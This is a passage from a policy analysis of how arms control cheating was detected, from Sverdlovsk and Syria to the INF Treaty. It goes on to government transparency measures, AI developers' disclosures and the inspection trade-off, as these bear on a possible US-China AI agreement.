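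In April 1979, workers at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Anthrax spores drifted over people downwind. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records, so nobody knows the true toll. Officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

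American intelligence doubted this within a year, partly because a physician had reported symptoms that bad meat could not explain. But it got important details wrong. In 1986 it estimated that an explosion had released 10 kilograms of spores, about a hundred times as much as Smithson thinks escaped. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, later said that American estimates of the Soviet programme "never had a whole lot of credibility". Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. In the early 1990s Meselson led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

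### Defectors and staged visits

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in late 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He also disproved the common assumption in London and Washington that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological weapons.

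The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit. According to Smithson, the Politburo approved visits only to sites that staff had already cleaned up, and Gorbachev separately ordered weapons work to resume afterwards. The experts went to four institutes in January 1991, and David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, described the visits in a chapter of *Verification Yearbook 2002* (2002). At one institute, officials used a false quarantine to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At another, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts claimed that milling machines suited to making germ weapons were for grinding salt. The cover stories were unconvincing, but the visitors couldn't take documents or agree with their hosts on what samples they could collect,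 so they left with strong suspicions and little proof.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted the violation in early 1992 and promised to end the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected the same year and described its weapons in detail. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that experts could visit any non-military biological site at any time. Several more visits followed, but Russia never let the experts into its military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed. Kelly thought the West had put less pressure on Russia because of its political turmoil. Russian diplomats soon went back to blaming tainted meat for the anthrax outbreak. In 2025 the US government said Russia was modernising its old germ weapons sites.

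### Why American openness did not reassure Moscow

The United States ended its own biological weapons programme publicly. Richard Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, and journalists watched the weapons being destroyed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

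Many Soviet officials believed, or said they believed, that the American programme had continued in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because of this false belief. American deception may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that American counterintelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden programme.

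It is hard to tell how sincere the belief was. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, but that the reports reaching military planners exaggerated American capabilities because exaggeration brought in money. Alibek's experience fits this account. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet tour of four American sites, where he saw rusting equipment and derelict filling lines, and by his own account the tour convinced him that the Americans had stopped. It did not persuade the Soviet institutions that depended on the American threat. His superiors still wanted a report that would help them keep the Soviet programme, and the Soviet side claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability.

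### Syria cheated under inspection

Syria cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention even though that treaty has inspectors, unlike the one the Soviet Union violated. Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken them all out of the country by June 2014.

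Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in the declaration. They detected traces of nerve agent chemicals at places where Syria had declared none. Syria repeatedly amended its account, and the amendments raised new questions. Meanwhile the attacks continued. A joint panel of the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible for a sarin attack that killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The OPCW's members then authorised the OPCW itself to name attackers, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

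The weapons began to appear only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors working with the new government uncovered a large undeclared cache, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In October, it handed over 100,000 documents on Assad's chemical program (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, 2026). The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, but the OPCW's head also praised its cooperation in November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's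 cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

The inspectors therefore knew within about a year that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it took them twelve years and a revolution to find what was missing. Inspections were almost certain to raise suspicion but not likely to detect violations in time, because the inspectors could not find the weapons and Russia protected Syria from the Security Council. The inspections were still useful, because Assad could not use the 1,300 tonnes that had left the country.

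Inspectors did better in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons, and Iraq claimed to have none. Allied bombers had missed its main biological weapons factory because nobody had identified it. But Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, supposedly for its health ministry. That was far more than its hospitals could use. Inspectors kept asking where the rest had gone, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological warfare agents. The inspectors had wide powers and the backing of severe economic sanctions, terms that no great power would accept in an AI agreement.

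### A radar and a missile

States can also catch violations from outside the other country, using their own satellites, signals intelligence and other tools, known as national technical means. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

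The United States declared the radar a violation in 1985, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and began to dismantle the radar. In *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), a symposium record published by the National Institute for Public Policy, former American arms control official Susan Koch gives some of the credit to persistent American pressure. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study from the same think tank, that the change came from Soviet politics under Gorbachev. Both factors probably mattered. The Soviet Union also had fairly little to lose, because it had chosen the site partly to avoid the cost of building further north.

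Russia's later violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was harder to prove. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to American officials, Russia tested a new missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test might look legal alone, but together they showed that Russia had a banned missile. Christopher Ford, another former official at the symposium, dated the first tests to 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, Russia began deploying the missile by early 2017, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the violation throughout and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

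Satellites and other outside sensors worked well in these cases because radars are very large and missiles have to be flight-tested. They revealed much less about Biopreparat, whose buildings looked like ordinary factories. Detecting the missile took less time than responding to it. Ford said France and Germany were slow to accept the evidence because they feared losing the treaty.

### Do autocracies cheat more?

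Dodge concludes from a century of cases that authoritarian states break arms control agreements when it suits them, while democracies honor even the spirit of theirs. She argues that America's divided government and relative transparency make deliberate cheating "nearly impossible". But she thinks democracies are bad at punishing other states' violations, because a government that has praised a treaty to its voters doesn't want to admit that the treaty has failed.

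The INF case supports the second claim well, but the first is harder to establish from a list of violations. Koch's four cases were interwar Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea, and she acknowledged that the sample might be skewed because every case involved cheating. She also observed that the United States now seeks arms control only with authoritarian states. If so, nearly all the violations it discovers will be by authoritarian states, regardless of how often each type of regime cheats. The alliance statistics described earlier are better for comparing rates, though they provide little evidence about secret weapons.

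Dodge's case is stronger if violations by closed states are harder to catch. Suppose outsiders eventually catch 70% of violations by open states and 40% of those by closed states, and have so far caught 7 and 12 respectively. The true totals would then be 10 and 30, a wider gap than the known cases suggest. But this argument assumes that outsiders look equally hard at both kinds of state. American agencies spent enormous sums watching the Soviet Union, and no one has made a comparable effort to find violations by America's allies.

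Germany is an awkward case for Dodge. Its secret rearmament began in the 1920s, under the democratic Weimar Republic, and the army carried out some of it in the Soviet Union. Germany's open institutions exposed part of this. In December 1926 the politician Philipp Scheidemann described the army's Soviet dealings in parliament, and the government fell the next day. But rearmament continued, and in 1931 a court convicted the journalist Carl von Ossietzky of treason for publishing an article about the secret air force.

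South Korea is a smaller and more recent example. In 2004 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982, when the country was a military-backed dictatorship, and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, when it was a democracy. It had not reported either experiment at the time. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It disclosed the work within months of accepting stricter inspections, which would probably have exposed it anyway. The IAEA expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council.

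American conduct under the germ weapons convention is more ambiguous. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that government agencies had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, built a small germ factory from commercial equipment, and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. American officials said the work was legal because it was defensive, and the convention permits research for protection. But the United States had left the work out of its annual declarations to other members, according to diplomats cited by Jenni Rissanen in *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Earlier that year it had rejected a draft verification agreement and also the negotiations themselves, a further step that few states had expected (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). Other governments had to rely on the United States' own judgment that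 its intentions were defensive. The projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and no evidence suggests that they were meant for attack. But the American assurance does not settle the question, because Soviet scientists were also told that their work was defensive.

Open states may be more tempted to reinterpret a treaty than to violate it in secret. In 1985, the same year it condemned the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the missile defence treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Senator Sam Nunn checked the records of the original ratification debate and rejected the new reading, and Congress refused to pay for such tests. American institutions restrained the government, but only after it had tried to loosen the rules.

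Autocracies have also complied with arms control agreements. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. Russia began its banned tests seven years after those inspections ended. Kazakhstan, under an authoritarian president, gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. Dodge would answer that states disarm when relations have already improved, so the treaties achieved little. That may be true of the INF Treaty, but Syria gave up most of its declared chemical arsenal to governments that wanted Assad gone.

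A closed state can also look guilty even after it has stopped cheating. By 2003 Iraq no longer had stocks of biological or chemical weapons, but it had lied for so long and destroyed so many weapons without keeping records that the United States and Britain did not believe its denials and invaded.

| Case | What the government hid | How long | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
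| Soviet germ weapons | A programme with about 65,000 staff | 17 years after the treaty took effect | Defectors, after an accident raised suspicion | An admission, but no access to military sites |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The radar's purpose | Satellites found it during construction; six years of denial | Satellites | The Soviet Union dismantled it |
| Russia's INF missile | The missile's range | About six years from first test to public accusation | American intelligence | Russia deployed it and the treaty ended |
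| Syrian chemical weapons | Part of the arsenal | Over 12 years | Inspectors found gaps; a new government helped find the weapons | Lost voting rights, then destruction after Assad fell |
| Iraqi germ weapons | Past production and a factory | Four years after the Gulf War | Inspectors and import records | Inspectors destroyed the factory |
| South Korean nuclear experiments | Small laboratory tests | 4 and 22 years | The government declared them | A rebuke |
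| American biodefence projects | Work of disputed legality | Up to about four years | Newspaper reporters | No formal finding |

These cases suggest that open states run fewer large secret programmes, which is the most important part of Dodge's claim. The evidence that outsiders catch open states sooner is weaker, since South Korea's plutonium experiment stayed hidden for 22 years, partly under democratic governments. Closed states also seem to confess fully only when the leadership changes. Gorbachev admitted to a radar that his predecessors had started, Yeltsin admitted to Biopreparat, and Assad's successors admitted to his arsenal. China's party leadership has not changed hands in that way since 1949, so there might be no successor willing to reveal a Chinese violation.

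### What a hidden AI project would have in common with Biopreparat

A secret AI project would resemble Biopreparat more than a radar or a missile, because its facilities could also do legitimate commercial work. A government could have most engineers work on separate pieces without telling them what the finished system was for. Foreign experts might also disbelieve an AI researcher who defected and accurately described an unexpected advance. When Alibek described how Soviet scientists had engineered germs to resist medicines, one American specialist dismissed his account as "sheer fantasy".

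But the project might need far less time and far fewer people, which would make defectors a weaker safeguard. Suppose 100 people know enough to expose it, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one comes forward is 75% over 14 years, roughly the time between the convention taking effect and Pasechnik's defection, but below 10% over a single year. If an open society raised each person's chance to 1%, the one-year chance would be 63%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that openness matters more for a short violation than for a long one, because a long one leaves more time for someone to come forward even in a closed state.

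The largest AI training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them harder to hide. Few manufacturers make the chips, so investigators could try to trace where they went, as they did with Iraq's growth media. Whether that would be enough to find a hidden data centre depends on monitoring methods that a later section examines.

Physical evidence is a bigger problem for an AI agreement. Deaths in Sverdlovsk revealed the leak, and inspectors in Syria could still find rockets 13 years after the Ghouta attack. A training run would probably injure nobody nearby, and its operators could delete the records and copy the finished model to another site within hours. Inspectors who arrived a year later might find only computers doing ordinary work, so the agreement would need to provide for collecting evidence during training.

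## Can a government's openness be measured, and does it earn rivals' trust?

Journalists watched the United States destroy its germ weapons, but Soviet officials still suspected a hidden programme. A government may publish reliable economic figures but hide how it makes decisions, or debate its policies in public but keep its weapons secret. A rival considering an AI agreement would care most about the government's decisions and military capability, but researchers' best measures of openness cover economic data.

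### Openness about data

In 2014 Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland published the HRV index, which measures how open governments are about data. Many governments leave gaps in the World Bank's large collection of national statistics. The index treats these gaps as evidence of secrecy, so it doesn't depend on experts' opinions of each country.

Some gaps are more informative than others. The index estimates a transparency score, T, for each country in each year. The chance that the country reports a particular statistic is

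1 / (1 + e^−(δ + βT))

where δ is high for statistics that most governments report, and β is high for statistics that mainly open governments report. Suppose population figures have δ = 2 and β = 0.2, and unemployment figures have δ = 0 and β = 1.5. A secretive government with T = −1 reports its population 86% of the time, and an open one with T = 1 does so 90% of the time. For unemployment, the chances are 18% and 82%. A missing unemployment figure therefore lowers a country's score much more than a missing population figure.

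The World Bank and other international bodies delete figures that fail basic standards, so a government can't score well just by filling in the form, though it might with false figures that look plausible. A low score may also reflect a slow or poor statistics office. The original index showed openness falling around the world after 2005. *Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) updated the index to cover 149 countries up to 2015, and the fall disappeared because many figures had arrived late.

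Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland found in 2011 that democracies report more data than autocracies on average, even after accounting for income. Croatia's score jumped between 1999 and 2000, when its authoritarian president died and his party lost power. But the two groups overlap. Madagascar had low scores throughout the original index, even though its voters replaced the president twice in the 1990s.

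The index ends too early to cover recent changes in the United States and China. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate passed 21%, and resumed five months later with a new method that left out students. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak jobs figures. The bureau continued to publish, but the dismissal gave outsiders a reason to worry about its independence.

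Autocrats have a domestic reason for secrecy. Hollyer and colleagues estimate that, when the economy was not growing, a one-point rise in an autocracy's transparency score was associated with a 25 to 34% higher risk, at any given time, that it would become a democracy. They argue that published statistics help citizens learn that others are also dissatisfied, which makes protests easier to organise. A rival should therefore be careful about treating Chinese secrecy as a sign of hostile plans, because a one-party government with peaceful aims would also have reason to hide bad news.

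### Openness about decisions and weapons

Researchers mostly rely on expert judgment to measure how open governments are about their decisions. V-Dem scores countries on matters such as censorship and whether the legislature questions officials, using a statistical model that adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. Reporters Without Borders scores press freedom by combining a questionnaire with a count of abuses against journalists. In 2025 it ranked the United States 57th of 180 countries and China 178th.

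Democracies and autocracies overlap less on these measures than on economic data, partly because V-Dem includes freedom of expression in its definition of democracy. This makes it hard to use the measures to test whether openness matters apart from the rest of democracy. A study could find that countries with a free press are peaceful when some other feature of democracy is the cause.

The United Nations asks its members to report their military spending every year, but most usually don't. China has taken part since 2007, but its published budget leaves out some military costs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent $314 billion in 2024, about a third more than the official budget of roughly $231 billion. American budget documents are far more detailed, though the United States publishes little beyond the total for its intelligence agencies. Either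 government could hide a secret AI project within a larger sum for computing, so even an accurate total would reveal little about whether the government was keeping to an AI limit.

### Can rivals recognise a peaceful democracy?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that democracies with peaceful aims can escape much of the security dilemma because they make policy in public. A democratic leader who wanted to conquer a neighbour would have to win over legislators, party members and voters, and foreign diplomats could follow the debate and notice if few people supported expansion. A closed state might be just as peaceful but would have more trouble proving it. Kydd thought foreigners could still learn something about a closed state's aims from its ideology and how it treated minorities and weak neighbours. He relied on theory and historical examples rather than a statistical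 test.

If Kydd is right, China should be able to judge American intentions better than the United States can judge Chinese ones. This would help an AI agreement only if what Chinese officials learned reassured them. If most American politicians said in open debate that they wanted to win the AI race, Chinese officials would correctly conclude that an American promise of restraint had weak support.

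Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued in 1999 that openness often makes a crisis worse. They studied seven crises in which neither side wanted war, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Four led to war anyway. Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, a summary of their article, reports that openness often increased tension, although its effect before the First World War was unclear.

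Finel and Lord's clearest example is the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt. Egypt's president, Nasser, could read a great deal about Israeli politics, but newspapers emphasised the most belligerent statements and also reported that Israelis were divided over how to respond. Finel and Lord think Nasser had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed, and that this encouraged him to think he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain.

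When Britain and France disputed territory on the Upper Nile in 1898, both had a free press, and newspapers on each side gave more space to threats than to conciliatory remarks. The governments kept talking in secret, and France eventually gave way. Bargaining in public may also give negotiators a reason to take a hard line so that they look tough to voters at home, an effect that *Open-door or closed-door?* models.

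An example with invented numbers shows how both arguments could be right. Suppose 30% of political speeches are hostile in a peaceful democracy and 60% in an aggressive one, and a rival thinks the two equally likely. If the rival reads ten speeches chosen at random and three are hostile, the chance that the country is peaceful rises from 50% to 86%. Now suppose newspapers are 3.5 times as likely to report a hostile speech as a conciliatory one. Even if the country is peaceful, about six of every ten reported speeches will be hostile. A rival who reads ten such speeches, six of them hostile, and thinks they are typical will put the chance that the country is peaceful at only 13%. A rival who knows exactly how biased the newspapers are can correct for it and arrive at 84%. Openness therefore helps a rival government more if it employs good analysts and listens to them than if its leader relies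 on headlines.

Finel and Lord's choice of cases limits what they can show. They studied only crises, so they would have missed any dispute that openness kept from becoming one. They also left out crises in which one side wanted war, where public debate might expose an aggressor in time. Finel and Lord thought openness might be good on balance. Lord later wrote that it was, but that it was "unlikely to be an easy route to peace".

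An AI agreement would probably face both situations. In the years before signing, Chinese analysts could follow hearings in Congress and judge how much support a limit had, as Kydd would expect. During a sudden AI incident, they might have only hours to decide which of many angry statements represented the president's view. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September could help, since a private message from the White House would be easier to interpret than a day of American television coverage.

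### Does openness itself make the difference?

The statistical evidence on openness and peace mostly concerns the press. Douglas Van Belle found in 1997 that two countries with a free press very rarely fought each other, and argued that press freedom explained peace between democracies better than elections did. But nearly all the countries with a free press were also democracies, so the evidence cannot fully separate the two explanations. Potter and Baum found in their work on threats, described earlier, that media access and a strong opposition work together, which suggests that looking for a separate effect of openness may be a mistake.

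The HRV index is better at separating openness from democracy because it varies widely among autocracies. The results on protest and regime change come from comparing autocracies with one another, so they cannot simply reflect a difference between autocracies and democracies. But they concern domestic politics, not whether foreign governments trust the country. Countries with higher scores attract more investment, including from abroad. This is a kind of trust, but it is trust that a government is likely to pay its debts, and a rival needs to know whether that government is hiding a weapon.

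Finel and Lord also studied a different kind of transparency from the one the HRV index measures. They defined it as the availability of information about "governmental preferences, intentions, and capabilities" (quoted in Comor, *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*, 2002). The index measures none of these directly. A government could report every economic statistic and still run a secret weapons programme, so a high score is weak evidence that it would keep an AI restraint commitment.

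### What American and Chinese AI developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, is a more direct measure of openness about AI. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models, such as whether the company discloses the computing power used in the final training run. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the researchers had made some questions stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26. The American companies other than IBM averaged 36.5. IBM scored 95, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 14.

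The totals hide a difference in what the companies disclose. This table shows the percentage of points that some of them earned in four areas:

| Company | Model design | Computing power | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 60 | 57 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 60 | 71 |
| Google | 0 | 11 | 20 | 43 |
| Meta | 75 | 22 | 20 | 29 |
| xAI | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 75 | 44 | 20 | 0 |
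| Alibaba | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the most about risks but nothing about computing power, which a cap on training runs would limit. DeepSeek disclosed the type and number of chips it used and the length of its final training run, so outsiders can estimate the computing power. Some American analysts still suspected that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted. Wan and colleagues also found that the developers whose models were thought to use the most computing power were the least open about it.

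These comparisons are rough. Only two of the companies were Chinese, and the models covered, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, are now old. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. They acknowledge that their questions may reflect Western assumptions and miss how Chinese companies report to their government.

American companies have a clearer lead in publishing their safety plans. In July 2026, a panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B−. Alibaba Cloud, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai received a D, and DeepSeek a D−. All five American companies in the index had published a safety framework, which explains how a developer will identify and respond to serious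 risks, but none of the three Chinese companies had. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, according to China Daily, though one of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as generic.

Chinese law helps explain the difference. Companies must file information about their algorithms with regulators and carry out security assessments before launching a product, so they may disclose a good deal to the state that foreigners never see. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. This arrangement may help Beijing supervise its companies but does little to reassure Washington.

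Some Chinese test results are public. In 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and judged two of them high risk and nine medium risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the institute released the full results. But most of the results in the institute's wider safety report were anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. One unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful content rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. Concordia AI also reports that Chinese tests focus more than foreign ones on compliance with domestic laws and values, and less on the most extreme risks and malicious use.

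More disclosure by American companies does not necessarily make American restraint more believable. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Chinese officials can read the revised frameworks and may reasonably conclude that the companies would resist a limit unless Chinese developers accepted the same one. The institute also could not check whether the companies' statements were true.

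### What open weights reveal

Chinese companies release the weights of their leading models more often than most of their American rivals do. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with suitable computers can use them to run the model. Foreign governments can therefore test these Chinese models without the developers' permission. The American think tank CNAS (2026) has recommended that the Department of Energy set up a classified programme to do this.

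Testing the weights shows what a model can do, but not what data the developer trained it on or exactly how much computing power the training used. Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. More importantly for an agreement, a released model shows only the minimum that its developer can achieve. The developer may have a stronger model that it has not released, or be planning a training run that would break the agreement's limit.

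Chinese companies could also become less open. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October it covered new Chinese export controls on AI, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of model weights.

A developer can also be open about a model without releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of Mythos, a model whose release it had restricted because of the model's hacking ability. Chinese officials could learn from the assessment that Mythos existed and what Anthropic thought it could do, which open weights for an older model would not have shown them. But they could not run Mythos to check whether the assessment was accurate.

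## Why do rivals refuse inspections that would prove compliance?

A government could prove that it was keeping an AI agreement by opening its data centres to its rival, just as Anthropic could let Chinese officials check its claims about Mythos by running the model. Governments have rarely agreed to this kind of access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the real obstacle is a "transparency-security trade-off", in which access that proves a state's compliance may also show its rival how to defeat it. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that each side fears secret cheating, but enough inspectors could expose it.

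### How much monitoring is too much?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build new weapons and another wants to prevent this. In each round, the worried state either takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers to settle their dispute. The state that could arm then decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment may fail, but if it succeeds, everyone learns of the new weapons and the balance of power shifts.

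Without monitors, the worried state relies on satellites and spies to notice the investment in time. Monitors improve its chances, but they may also bring home a list of targets or the names of disgruntled officers. If d is the chance of catching a cheat, a deal with monitors is possible only when

d_min ≤ d ≤ d_max

d_min is the least monitoring that deters cheating. It rises when a state could arm quickly or would gain a great deal by arming. d_max is the most monitoring the inspected state can safely allow. Above that level, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal.

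A simplified, invented example shows how the two limits can conflict. Suppose the inspected state would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. By the compliance condition from the first section, the probability of detection, d, must be above 60/100, or 0.6. Satellites and spies alone provide a d of 0.3. The deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state, which could get 20 by attacking with what it already knows. Inspections raise the value of an attack slightly if the sites hold few other secrets and greatly if they hold many.

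| Chance of catching a cheat | Value of an attack, few secrets | Value of an attack, many secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no inspections) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 110 |

If the sites hold few secrets, any level of monitoring between 0.6 and 0.9 supports a deal. If they hold many, no deal is possible, because the inspecting state is tempted to attack once monitoring reaches 0.5, which is too low to deter cheating.

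The model implies that a deal would always be possible if monitors learned nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat, because the worried state would see any build-up as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal. This result assumes that a state can achieve little before its rival reacts. But a government that had stopped its own AI research to honour an agreement might need months to restart it, and a rival could use those months to break out of the agreement.

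The model is also a reason not to treat secrecy as evidence of cheating. In it, a state keeps monitors out even when there is no deal to break and everyone knows it is arming, because monitors would weaken it in a fight.

### What governments were afraid to show

Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Office also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials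 took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

Democracies have refused inspections too. Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to verify any limits on armies and air forces, because a country could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military production. Britain objected. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build in plain view, so compliance could be checked without inspectors.

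These cases show that officials worried about the trade-off, but they don't show how often it was decisive. A government that is cheating can also claim to fear spies. The Soviet Union, for example, complained of espionage for decades, and it was hiding a germ weapons programme.

### Is the trade-off worse for closed states?

Coe and Vaynman expect open states to find inspections less dangerous. If a free press already reports on the armed forces and civilian firms own the sites, inspectors will learn little new. In a closed state, inspectors might discover corruption, economic weakness or divisions in the army, which domestic opponents and foreign enemies could use.

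In the invented example, suppose outsiders would catch an open state's cheating with probability 0.5 even without inspections, and an attack on it is already worth 30 because so much is public. Even if its sites hold many secrets, raising d to 0.6 makes the attack worth only 45, so a deal is possible. But an agreement between an open state and a closed one requires monitoring of both, so American openness could not make up for Chinese secrecy. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and find that no deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either.

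Soviet behaviour up to the mid-1980s fits the argument. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual surveillance flights as a cover for spying. In early 1963 it offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. American analysts thought Soviet leaders mainly feared revealing targets, but also objected to having an authority they did not control on Soviet territory. Moscow had accepted inspections in 1959 for Antarctica, where it had little to hide, so it did not object to inspections as such.

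The United States looked more willing than the Soviet Union to accept inspections, partly because its officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe at home, confident that Moscow would reject them. In the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators began by asking for inspections anytime, anywhere. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could demand entry to plants that made stealth technology, or even to a breakfast cereal factory. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the American proposal would have kept them at the gates.

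Narrower inspections made the treaty possible. One Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one with identical first stages. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its container and reveal little else. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were, which he called "all that shame". The civilians overruled him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country, and inspections might even help Mikhail Gorbachev supervise the armed forces.

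The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. A closed government can therefore accept inspectors if it decides their access is narrow enough and the secrets at risk are not vital. It probably helped that the secrets embarrassed the army more than they threatened Gorbachev. Saddam Hussein's secrets were mainly a threat to Saddam himself.

Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* offers another explanation. Political upheaval in a hostile country can make its rivals less sure that it would cheat. A deal then becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the old suspicion was right. Gorbachev's reforms had this effect in Washington, and Ronald Reagan's political troubles may have had it in Moscow. This explains the timing better than the scanner does, though the scanner helps explain why both sides could accept the result.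 American politics today is volatile enough to raise similar doubts in Beijing, but Xi's long rule gives Washington less reason to revise its view of China.

### How common is verification?

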